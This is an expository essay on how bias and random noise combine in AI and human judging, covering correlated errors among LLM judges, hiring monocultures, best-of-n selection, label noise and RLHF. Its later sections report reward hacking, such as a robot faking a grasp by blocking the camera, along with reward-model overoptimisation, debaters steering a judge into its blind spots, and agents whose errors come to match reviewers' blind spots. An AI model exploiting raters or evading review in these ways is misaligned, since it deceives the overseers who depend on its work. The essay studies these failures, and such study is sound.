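Suppose a model's error on each claim is a bias b plus a random deviation with standard deviation σ, and the deviations on different claims are independent. Over n claims, the bias adds n·b to the total. The variances of the deviations add up to nσ², so the combined deviation has a standard deviation of √n·σ. With b = 1, σ = 10 and n = 10,000, the bias makes the total 10,000 points too high, and the random deviations typically shift it by about 1,000 points either way. The two effects are equal at n = σ²/b², which here is 100 claims,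 and the random deviations matter more in batches smaller than that.

Adding up the harm to individuals reverses the ranking. If harm grows with the square of the error, the average harm per claim is b² + σ² = 101, of which noise accounts for 100, or about 99 percent. Squaring each error before adding prevents one person's gain from offsetting another's loss. An insurer that charges one customer $500 too much and another $500 too little collects the right total, but the second customer's gain does not compensate the first.

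A cut-off produces a similar split. Suppose the correct scores of the 10,000 claimants are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the agency approves everyone who scores at least 50. With bell-shaped noise of 10 points and no bias, it wrongly approves about 400 people and wrongly refuses about 400. With an upward bias of 1 point, it wrongly approves about 450 and wrongly refuses about 350. The total number of wrong decisions stays at about 800, but the agency now approves about 100 people too many. Its finance department would want to remove the bias first, while a lawyer for the refused claimants would want to reduce the noise.

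The √n rule holds only if the deviations are independent. If the agency scores 100 claims a day for 100 days, and all claims scored on the same day share one deviation, the standard deviation of the total rises from 1,000 points to 10,000. At that size, the noise affects the budget as much as the bias does.

### Averaging several runs of one model

An agency can also reduce noise on a single claim by scoring it several times and taking the average. How much this helps depends on how much of the noise changes from run to run. With k runs,

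mean squared error = b² + s² + o²/k

where o² is the occasion noise, which each run draws afresh, and s² is the part of the noise that recurs whenever the model sees the same file.

The model in the opening example has a bias of 1 and a noise variance of 64, so its mean squared error is 65, compared with 52 for the caseworker. If each run redraws all the noise, averaging four runs cuts the error to 1 + 64/4 = 17. If 48 of the 64 comes from noise that repeats on every run, averaging four runs cuts the error only to 1 + 48 + 16/4 = 53, still slightly above the caseworker's. Averaging six runs would bring it just below the caseworker's, but no number of runs could bring it below 49.

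The agency can find out how much of the noise recurs by scoring some files twice. The average squared difference between the two runs is 2o², which would be 128 if all the noise changed between runs and 32 if 48 of the 64 units of variance recurred.

Some current models usually give the same verdict when they judge an item again, so averaging their verdicts over repeated runs removes little error. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested models that mark writing against a list of criteria. In a spot check of 82 judgments, two runs of GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on 71. A classifier called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text, changed its verdict at least once on about 3 percent of items over five runs.

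People have the same limitation. Arbuzov says his model of decision systems can explain the finding that a person's second guess is worth less than someone else's guess. An agency might therefore do better to average the scores of several judges.

### The effective number of judges

Suppose k judges score the same claim. Their errors vary around a common bias with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

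σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With independent judges, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. The panel is therefore worth

k<sub>eff</sub> = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so if ρ is 0.25, even a thousand judges are worth no more than four independent ones. The common bias does not shrink at all.

In Arbuzov's example, twelve evaluators have lasting tendencies with a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because they had the same training. Averaging their scores reduces these tendencies, which he counts as bias, only as much as averaging the scores of 1.1 independent evaluators would. But it cuts their occasion noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The panel's scores would be far more repeatable than one evaluator's but almost as far from the truth, so a manager who judged the panel by its consistency would trust it too much.

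### How often models make the same mistakes

Companies train language models on much of the same text, so the models' errors could be highly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

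Models from the same company or with the same basic design made more similar errors. Accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are nearly right and could mislead even a competent reader. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Their measure of similarity is 0 when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they agree completely. They sorted the models into five groups by ability and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with ability, and question difficulty explained little of the increase.

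Models that judged other models' answers also gave higher scores to those similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged.

Other researchers have calculated the effective number of judges for actual panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Allowing more random variation in the answers made no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

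In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the judges picked the better of two responses. The main panel combined five small open models with two styles of prompt, making ten judges. A separate panel had three far more accurate models from competing companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On the same benchmark, these three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels products for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

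| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The effective number measures how much independent information a panel provides, but not how good its judges are. Several weak judges with different faults can be worse than a few strong ones with similar faults. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 pairs of responses. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed panel of eleven leading and small models had a much higher effective number, 3.8, but was right 91.5 percent of the time. The ten small judges were right only 60.3 percent of the time.

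A panel may still beat its members. *SynthAVE*'s panel outperformed each of its judges. Kohli's panel was no better than its best model, and was clearly worse on two other sets of questions.

Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison favours people, because the correct answers were the ones most of the same group of people chose. If most of them misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading was counted as correct.

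Models of different kinds may still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared 84 high-confidence errors by the classifier Jev with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The language models gave Jev's answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with an expected 50.3 percent if the errors had been independent. For a second classifier's high-confidence errors, the corresponding figures were 86.5 and 47.9 percent. Some of these errors are debatable, since human raters had disagreed on most of the Jev items that had several raters.

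### One model in place of many people

Replacing many officials with one model removes the differences between them. Suppose 100 benefits offices each make their own consistent error on chronic pain claims, and these errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The errors partly cancel, so the national average is typically off by about 1 point. If a single model with an error of the same typical size replaces them, its scores for chronic pain claims are all too high or all too low, typically by about 10 points, and so is the national average. A claimant who applies once faces the same expected squared error as before, but trying another office no longer helps.

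Researchers call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers an *algorithmic monoculture*. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) argue that an isolated arbitrary decision need not wrong the person it affects. They object when the same algorithm, or several built from the same data, arbitrarily excludes a person in many places. They point out that the thousands of officials one system can replace also used arbitrary criteria, but each used different ones.

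Job applications provide the best evidence of such repeated exclusion. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and pymetrics uses a separate model for each kind of job to decide from the results whether to recommend them. It reuses a person's results for 330 days, so when someone applies for several jobs in a year, similar models often assess the same data.

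Among people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4 percent for all ten. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8 percent of applicants, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. Bommasani and colleagues made a better comparison using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more people rejected everywhere than independent decisions would produce. They estimated that applicants would have to apply to 25 positions, instead of 10, to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent.

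Repeated rejection can be correct. Some people may suit few of the jobs they apply for, and several careful recruiters working independently would all turn them down. However, Bommasani and colleagues found that each of 939 sampled applicants would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of 495 models.

They also analysed the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues had sent to 108 companies, and found that rejections clustered about as much as chance would predict. They suggest that rejections may cluster more than this only when screening is centralised. But Kline and colleagues had designed their applicants to be equally attractive. Real applicants differ in quality, which would produce some clustering even if every company used its own recruiters.

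Across all pymetrics positions, the models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators may investigate a position if its ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. For Black applicants, 10.6 percent of the individual positions met both conditions.

Buying models from different vendors may not restore the variety in human employers' decisions. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reports that correlated biases in language models lead to unequal rates of exclusion from hiring. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen independently at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none, though some of those applicants may have been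 weak candidates.

### Is a monoculture harmful?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. If two firms share a ranking of three candidates, one firm hires the top candidate and the other hires the runner-up. One person is left without a job, just as when the firms use different rankings. A shared algorithm may change who that person is, but it does not exclude more people. It can also make discrimination easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine.

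Their argument assumes a fixed number of places, which disability benefits don't have. If an agency approves everyone who qualifies, a second independent assessment can help a wrongly refused claimant without taking anything from another. It also gives unqualified claimants another chance to be approved. Suppose each assessment wrongly refuses 20 percent of qualified claimants and wrongly approves 10 percent of unqualified ones. If claimants need only one approval in three independent attempts, only 0.8 percent of qualified claimants are refused all three times, but about 27 percent of unqualified claimants are approved.

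Hedden and Raghavan think a stronger objection is that a monoculture wastes information. They describe a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan in which two firms each choose between their own algorithm and a more accurate shared one. Each firm does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, but if both use it, the two people they hire may be worse on average than if each firm had used its own. One remedy is to combine many algorithms into one that everyone uses, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical.

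Kim and colleagues tested some of these predictions by simulating a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. Firms hired fewer of the best applicants when they all used the same model than when they used different ones. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, because the models' accuracy mattered more than their similarity. The shared model had advantages for applicants. Those who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, and sending 30 applications instead of one only doubled the chance of being hired, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms chose randomly and independently. Independent errors therefore favour people who have the time and money to keep applying.

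### Spreading errors more fairly

One argument for preferring random errors is that they spread the harm, whereas a systematic bias concentrates it on the same people. Suppose an agency reassesses 1,000 people every year for ten years and wrongly refuses 10 percent of them each year, making 1,000 wrong refusals over the ten years. If a fixed bias causes them, the same 100 people are wrongly refused ten times each and the other 900 never are. If the errors are random and independent, people average one wrong refusal each, and only about 70 have three or more.

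Spreading the errors is better if people can survive one bad year but not ten, and worse if a single refusal does lasting damage, such as the loss of a home. With independent errors, about 650 of the 1,000 people would be wrongly refused at least once, compared with 100 under systematic bias.

The argument also requires errors to change from one assessment to the next, but stable pattern noise does not change. Random error also may not affect everyone equally. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) point out in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* that predictions can be less certain for people who are unusual or poorly represented in the data.

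Jain and colleagues nevertheless propose deliberately adding randomness when there are too few places for everyone with a good claim. They rely on the philosopher John Broome's view that a person with a slightly weaker claim should still have some chance. In a weighted lottery, each person's chance in a draw is the strength of their claim divided by the sum of all the remaining claims. If two people have claims of 0.6 and 0.4 and there is one place, their chances are 60 and 40 percent. Jain and colleagues add that predictions of who deserves a place are uncertain, so always choosing the top score treats those predictions as certain and can repeat the same mistake everywhere.

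Hedden and Raghavan question whether fairness requires a lottery when some people have stronger claims, and argue that a random procedure can be further from the fair result than a fixed one. If the fair chances are 90 and 10 percent, always choosing the stronger candidate is closer to those chances than tossing a coin. The same objection applies to an agency that leaves a model's random variation switched on and calls it a lottery. The variation gives people unequal chances, but nothing ensures that those chances match the strength of their claims.

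Some research funders already choose proposals partly at random. According to *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026), many do so to save the time reviewers spend debating tiny differences in quality. Supporters also hope lotteries will make decisions near the funding line less arbitrary. But in some designs, a small change in a review score can sharply alter a proposal's chances, which makes the decisions arbitrary again. The paper proposes a lottery in which the chance of funding rises smoothly with the score.

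Public resistance may limit such schemes. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) cites 2024 research that found a strong aversion to any deliberate randomness in automated decisions.

### Long chains of steps

AI agents often do tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones. If the steps add errors to a running figure, such as an account balance, the n and √n rule applies again, with steps in place of claims. But in many tasks a single wrong step spoils the result, and a later error in the opposite direction does not repair it.

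If each step fails independently with probability ε, the chance of completing T steps without a failure is (1 − ε)<sup>T</sup>. At a failure rate of 1 percent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a failure is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate. A small improvement per step can make a large difference over a long task. With 99 percent accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and with 99.9 percent accuracy, about 693.

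Real agents do not follow the formula closely. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of different lengths. One Qwen model completed 75.8 percent of the short tasks. The formula predicts that it would complete about 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2 percent. The average across all ten models fell only from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, while the formula predicts a fall to about 34 percent for a model that starts at that average.

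*Beyond pass@1* attributes the larger drops to agents persisting in a mistake once they have made it. Clustering of failures alone cannot explain the drops, because it leaves more runs without any failure. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 2 percent per step and the other half have none. The average is still 1 percent, but about 57 percent of 100-step runs have no failures, compared with 37 percent if every task had a 1 percent rate. A more likely reason is that each step becomes less reliable in a longer task, as Zhao found with chains of arithmetic. *Beyond pass@1* also has evidence of this, since one model stopped before finishing the first part of a task in 1 percent of short tasks and 25 percent of very long ones.

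*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, therefore treats the independence of failures as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It finds that runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. Failure also depends on the kind of task. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, agents that act in a physical or simulated setting can break down after a few steps, while agents that use websites may handle a similar number of steps.

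A second attempt is less likely to help if the same error tends to recur. If failures are independent and a test can identify an error-free run, making three attempts at the 100-step task raises the chance of at least one success from 37 to about 75 percent. But *LEAD* (2026) found that errors in long puzzles were concentrated on a few hard steps. An agent that always fails at the same step will fail on every attempt, so a check at that step would help more than another run. If failures are scattered over all the steps, checks are needed throughout. Catching and correcting nine out of ten failures as they occur would raise the chance of an error-free 100-step run to about 90 percent.

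## What selection and training do to each kind of error

Random errors largely cancel when the agency adds up all the scores, but not when it keeps only the highest, because a score is more likely to be the highest if chance has raised it. Training a model on human judgments also favours whatever the judges scored highly. It can remove much of the judges' random error, but it preserves the errors they share and sometimes enlarges them.

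### The best of sixteen

Suppose an agency has a language model write 16 drafts of a letter to a claimant, then sends the draft that a second model scores highest. All 16 drafts deserve exactly 50, and the second model has no bias but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 8 points. The scores will average about 50, but the highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft will score about 50 + 1.77 × 8 = 64. The agency will therefore overrate the letter it sends by about 14 points, even though the second model is unbiased.

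In auctions this is called the *winner's curse*. If several companies bid for an oil field that is worth the same to all of them, the one that overestimates its value most tends to win. The *optimizer's curse* is the same effect when one decision-maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Arbuzov shows that a precise estimate can be a handicap in an auction. If one of ten bidders knows the exact value and the other nine are as likely to guess too high as too low, the informed bidder wins only when all nine guess too low, about once in 512 auctions. This assumes that everyone bids their full estimate, which experienced bidders avoid.

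Real drafts differ in quality, which reduces the winner's curse. If their true quality has a standard deviation of 10, the scores have a variance of 100 + 64 = 164, and true quality accounts for 61 percent of it. The winner scores about 22.6 points above the average draft. About 61 percent of that lead, or 13.8 points, is real, and the other 8.8 points are luck. A perfect judge would pick a draft 17.7 points above average. Noise therefore lowers the quality of the agency's chosen draft by about 4 points, less than half of the 8.8 points by which the score overstates it.

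The agency can correct the winner's score by shrinking its lead to 61 percent of its original size, or it can score the winner again and ignore the first score. Scoring again removes only the part of the exaggeration that comes from occasion noise.

The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of candidates. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit for errors whose extremes are no more common than a bell curve's. With K candidates and a noise of σ, the winner's expected exaggeration is at most σ√(2 log K), plus any constant bias. The winner's expected quality is at most 2σ√(2 log K) below that of the best candidate. The table applies the limit on exaggeration to equally good drafts and a noise of 8.

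| Candidates | Average overstatement | Afrin and Shihab's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 4 | 8.2 points | 13.3 points |
| 16 | 14.1 points | 18.8 points |
| 100 | 20.1 points | 24.3 points |
| 1,000 | 25.9 points | 29.7 points |

Doubling the noise σ doubles the limit, but squaring the number of candidates raises it by only about 41 percent. For a panel of judges, σ is the noise in their average score.

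Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove a bound that holds whatever the shape of the error distribution. For 16 candidates with independent noise of 8 points each, the average overstatement cannot exceed about 22 points.

They also measured the effect by taking eight ways of running one Qwen model and picking the one with the highest score on a sample of questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. When each setup answered its own 8 questions, the winning score overstated the best setup's true accuracy by 18.9 percentage points. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the overstatement was 3.1 points. Sharing the questions gives each setup a longer test without using more questions. It also means that an easy set of questions raises all the scores together, which doesn't help any one setup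 win.

### Biases that change the winner

If the judge has a constant bias that adds 6 points to all 16 drafts, the same draft still wins. However, its score is 6 points further from the truth, and more drafts would clear a fixed pass mark.

A bias toward some feature, such as length, does change which draft a judge chooses. If a judge with no random error adds one point to the longest draft's score, that draft wins whenever the drafts are equally good.

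Noise can partly hide such a bias. Suppose two drafts are equally good, the judge gives the longer one 6 extra points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 8 points. The longer draft wins about 70 percent of the time. If the agency averages the scores from 16 independent runs, the standard deviation falls to 2 points and the longer draft wins about 98 percent of the time. Averaging makes the judge better at detecting real differences in quality, but when drafts are nearly equal, it also makes the bias more likely to determine the winner.

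Random error can also favour one group if that group's scores are noisier. Suppose everybody deserves 50, the judge favours neither group on average, and the pass mark is 66. About one candidate in 44 passes with a noise of 8, and about one in 32,000 with a noise of 4, so nearly all those who pass come from the noisier group. Arbuzov uses unequal noise to explain why small units tend to fill both ends of a ranking.

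Adding judges protects against selection only as far as their errors differ. Afrin and Shihab tested this with five AI judges that picked the best of 32 answers to school maths problems. Averaging all five judges' scores reduced the overstatement compared with using one judge, and raised the share of correct picks by about 3 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores reliably picked more correct answers than the plain average. Even so, the plain average picked a correct answer for only 10 percent of 120 test problems, although about 37 percent had at least one correct answer among the 32. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so these results are limited evidence about stronger ones.

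### Training on wrong labels

Developers often train a model on examples that people have labelled, sometimes wrongly. If the errors are random, the model can learn the right answer even when many of the labels are wrong.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, using 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct. The best network still recognised 91 percent of the digits in a test with correct labels. The random labels favoured no particular digit, so their effects roughly cancelled, while the few reliable labels consistently moved the network towards the right answer.

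This robustness requires more data. To reach 90 percent accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 correctly labelled images when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, with enough data, certain networks become as accurate as the task allows if the noise is symmetric, meaning that every wrong label is equally likely. The result holds for any error rate p below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For ten digits, that limit is 90 percent. At the limit, the correct label stops being the most common, because it appears with probability 1 − p and each wrong label appears with probability p/(K − 1).

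Rolnick and colleagues also skewed the wrong labels toward particular digits, so that a 4 might often be labeled 9. The networks performed about as well as they did with uniform noise until the most common wrong label became nearly as common as the right one.

These results also imply that networks will learn a systematic error. Suppose 40 percent of caseworkers wrongly refuse one kind of claim, and 60 percent wrongly refuse another kind. A network that learns the most common decision will correctly approve every claim of the first kind, but it will wrongly refuse every claim of the second, including those that 40 percent of caseworkers would have approved. More data from the same caseworkers will only make the network more certain.

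The errors in real training data may also be harder to average out than random labels on digits. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that when people choose the better of two answers, they disagree more on complex or ambiguous questions, and that models trained on these choices tend to memorise wrong patterns in them.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared the two kinds of error by training a system to predict human ratings from several AI judges' scores, then replacing some of the simulated human raters with faulty ones. Raters who erred randomly by 3 points harmed the system's predictions less than raters who were consistently up to 2 points too high or too low. Raters who used only a narrow part of the scale harmed them most.

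A model does not have to copy every systematic error in its training labels. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) discusses experiments in which a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels and became more accurate than the weaker model. One explanation is that networks prefer simple patterns. If the strong model already has a clear idea of the task, the intended rule may be simpler to learn than that rule plus all the weaker model's mistakes. But the strong model still copied some of the errors. A mistake such as "agree with the user" is itself a simple rule, so a preference for simplicity does not protect against it.

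Harris and colleagues then trained a Llama model on answers to political questions that had either a progressive or a conservative slant. Another AI model rated the Llama model as even-handed on 82 percent of test pairs before this training and about 50 percent afterwards. Labeling each answer's slant during training and asking the trained model for an unbiased answer brought the figure back to only 65 percent.

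### How a lean in raters becomes a reward

Companies use people's judgments to train language models through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The company then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual link between preferences and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a reward r, and that the chance P of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

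P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

Solving for the difference gives

r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub> = log(P / (1 − P))

If raters prefer A half the time, both answers have the same reward.

Suppose 70 percent of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85. If 20 percent of all verdicts flip at random, the recorded preference for A falls to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 percent, and the gap shrinks to 0.49. A still has the higher reward, and two equally good answers would still receive equal rewards.

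A consistent lean among raters creates a reward gap between styles of answer that should score equally. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work through a case in which 20 percent of the verdicts come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain style. Overall preference for that style rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, from 50 to 53 percent. The reward gap becomes log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, and hiring more raters under the same conditions would not reduce it.

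Training then enlarges the raters' 3-point lean. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the strength of this penalty is λ, ideal training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e<sup>0.12/λ</sup>. With λ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 3.3, so two answers that were equally likely become 77 and 23 percent likely, and the model leans 27 points towards the favoured answer.

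No one knows whether raters' moods do this in practice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that people who spend long hours with distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Their evidence about working conditions comes mostly from content moderation, a related job, and they have not measured the effect in preference data. They say their hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices were stable over time after researchers accounted for changes in topics, instructions and models.

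Other errors in judgment are well documented, but the standard method does not distinguish them from noise. It usually treats all comparisons as equally reliable, as Horter, Markham and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). They built training data in which three out of four preferred answers contained a known fallacy, such as continuing a project because of money already spent. An AI judge estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a fallacy, and the more likely ones were given less weight in training. The resulting model chose the sound answer more often than a model trained in the standard way. But the AI judge sometimes got the direction of a bias backwards, and correcting this took about 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias.

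### How much damage raters' errors can do

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be deadly, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that predicts their ratings perfectly must also predict when they will approve of something bad. A powerful AI that maximised those ratings would seek out such cases, and Yudkowsky thinks this would kill the raters.

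Zack Davis questions this in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the hopeful Simplicia. Simplicia cites the experiments with handwritten digits, where networks trained on twenty noisy labels for each correct one still did well. She asks why biased ratings should lead to catastrophe when those results suggest a small loss of performance.

One reply is that the networks did well only while the correct label was still the most common. Yudkowsky worries about cases where most raters make the same mistake, and judging by the experiments, the network will learn that mistake. Another reply is that 90 percent accuracy is impressive for reading digits but may be far too low for a system whose rare errors could be disastrous.

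Models have exploited raters' errors. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot trained on human comparisons to grasp a ball. It learned instead to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the raters.

Simplicia's side can answer that the robot learned everything from raters, whereas a language model first learns from an enormous amount of text and RLHF then changes it only somewhat. A 2020 study of summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues gives some support to both views. As they relaxed the penalty for moving away from the original model, people at first preferred the new summaries. As they relaxed it further, people liked the summaries less and less while the reward model's predictions kept rising, because the extra optimisation exploited the reward model's errors.

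So models can learn and exploit raters' shared errors, and the damage increases with the pressure to score well. None of these experiments shows whether the result would be fatal. That depends on how hard developers optimize future systems for high scores, and on whether people notice the errors before the systems become dangerous.

### When a model rewards itself

Some developers replace human raters with the model's own judgment. One method has the model answer a question several times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards every attempt that gave it. This can turn random errors into systematic ones.

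Suppose seven of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, two give the right answer, and one gives a different wrong answer. The method rewards the seven but not the two, so nine of the ten rewards are wrong. If the seven had been right, all ten rewards would have been correct. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) find in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* that such training therefore tends to reinforce the mistakes a model is most confident in.

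A model might at first give the right answer to a question in 40 percent of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 45 percent. The wrong answer will usually win a vote among many attempts. Each round of training then makes it more common, until the model may give it every time. Further attempts would then no longer reveal the error, even though it began partly as occasion noise.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues also added errors to the rewards of a small Qwen model learning arithmetic. Random errors slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and at high levels they made training collapse. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Combining the votes of several different models improved on the best self-rewarding method by 6.2 percent and came within 3.6 percent of training with verified answers. This helps because different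 models are less likely to be confident in the same mistake.

### Debate before a fallible judge

As AI systems become more capable, people may be unable to judge their work unaided. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, includes using AI to help with oversight. One method is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person judges only the smaller questions the argument depends on.

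In May 2025, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute examined what happens when the human judge makes mistakes. They treat the judge as someone who may answer the same question differently when asked again.

Sampling the judge's answer several times and taking the majority reduces the effect of random variation. If the judge answers a yes-or-no question correctly 70 percent of the time, and each answer is independent, the majority of 11 answers is right about 92 percent of the time. But if something about the question misleads the judge, and only 30 percent of its answers are correct, the majority of 11 is right about 8 percent of the time. In that case, repeating the question makes the result worse, so the debate must reach its conclusion through other questions.

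Nobody knows in advance which questions will mislead the judge. Hilton and Irving therefore assume only that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, and propose a rule for a debate in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it:

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of all questions.
2. Whenever the debate puts one of those questions to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

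If Alice's case rests on a single question, Bob can win by putting that question in his set, but he cannot overwrite all her lines of argument if she has many separate ones. In theory, with debaters of unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would survive errors on any fraction ε of the questions. Bob's changes represent the worst mistakes the judge could make, so a claim that survives them should also survive the judge's real mistakes.

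The rule can also reject true claims. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the questions relevant to a claim may be such a small share of all questions that Bob could overwrite them all.

The unsolved problem is which distribution of questions to use when measuring ε. Suppose people are wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet. Skilled debaters could steer the debate into that 1 percent, and the judge would then be wrong on every question that mattered. The agency's caseworkers could face the same problem if a model learned to refer only the cases that confuse them.

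Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask. They can observe those questions, but would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly. Checking that assumption requires known answers, which are often missing. One suggestion in the discussion of the proposal was to compare the judge with teams of experts who have more time. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it slightly, but this bases ε on usefulness rather than safety.

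### Errors that reviewers miss

Irving also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which is about AI agents that do research on making AI safe. The paper argues that these agents could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even with no intent to deceive, because training for human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

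Suppose an agent's reports initially contain 100 errors, 50 of each of two kinds, and that these errors are unrelated to the reviewers' weaknesses. Reviewers catch 90 percent of one kind, such as wrong sums, and 10 percent of the other, such as a test that doesn't measure what it is supposed to. Suppose training then eliminates errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them.

| | Before training | After training |
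|---|---|---|
| Errors that are easy to spot | 50 | 5 |
| Errors that are hard to spot | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 50% | 18% |
| Errors that get past review | 50 | 41 |

The agent has improved, but reviewers now catch a much smaller share of its errors. Those errors were once random with respect to human blind spots and have come to match them. The number of undetected errors still falls in this example, but it would rise if training also taught the agent to make weak work more persuasive, or if reviewers checked less carefully because they saw fewer obvious mistakes.

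Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why an agent's errors may be harder to find than a person's. Some of the agent's errors will be unlike human mistakes. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested, which a human researcher would be unlikely to do. Agents also produce more work than people can read closely, and copies of one model may repeat an error throughout that work. Ten studies that rely on the same false assumption could then be mistaken for ten independent pieces of evidence.

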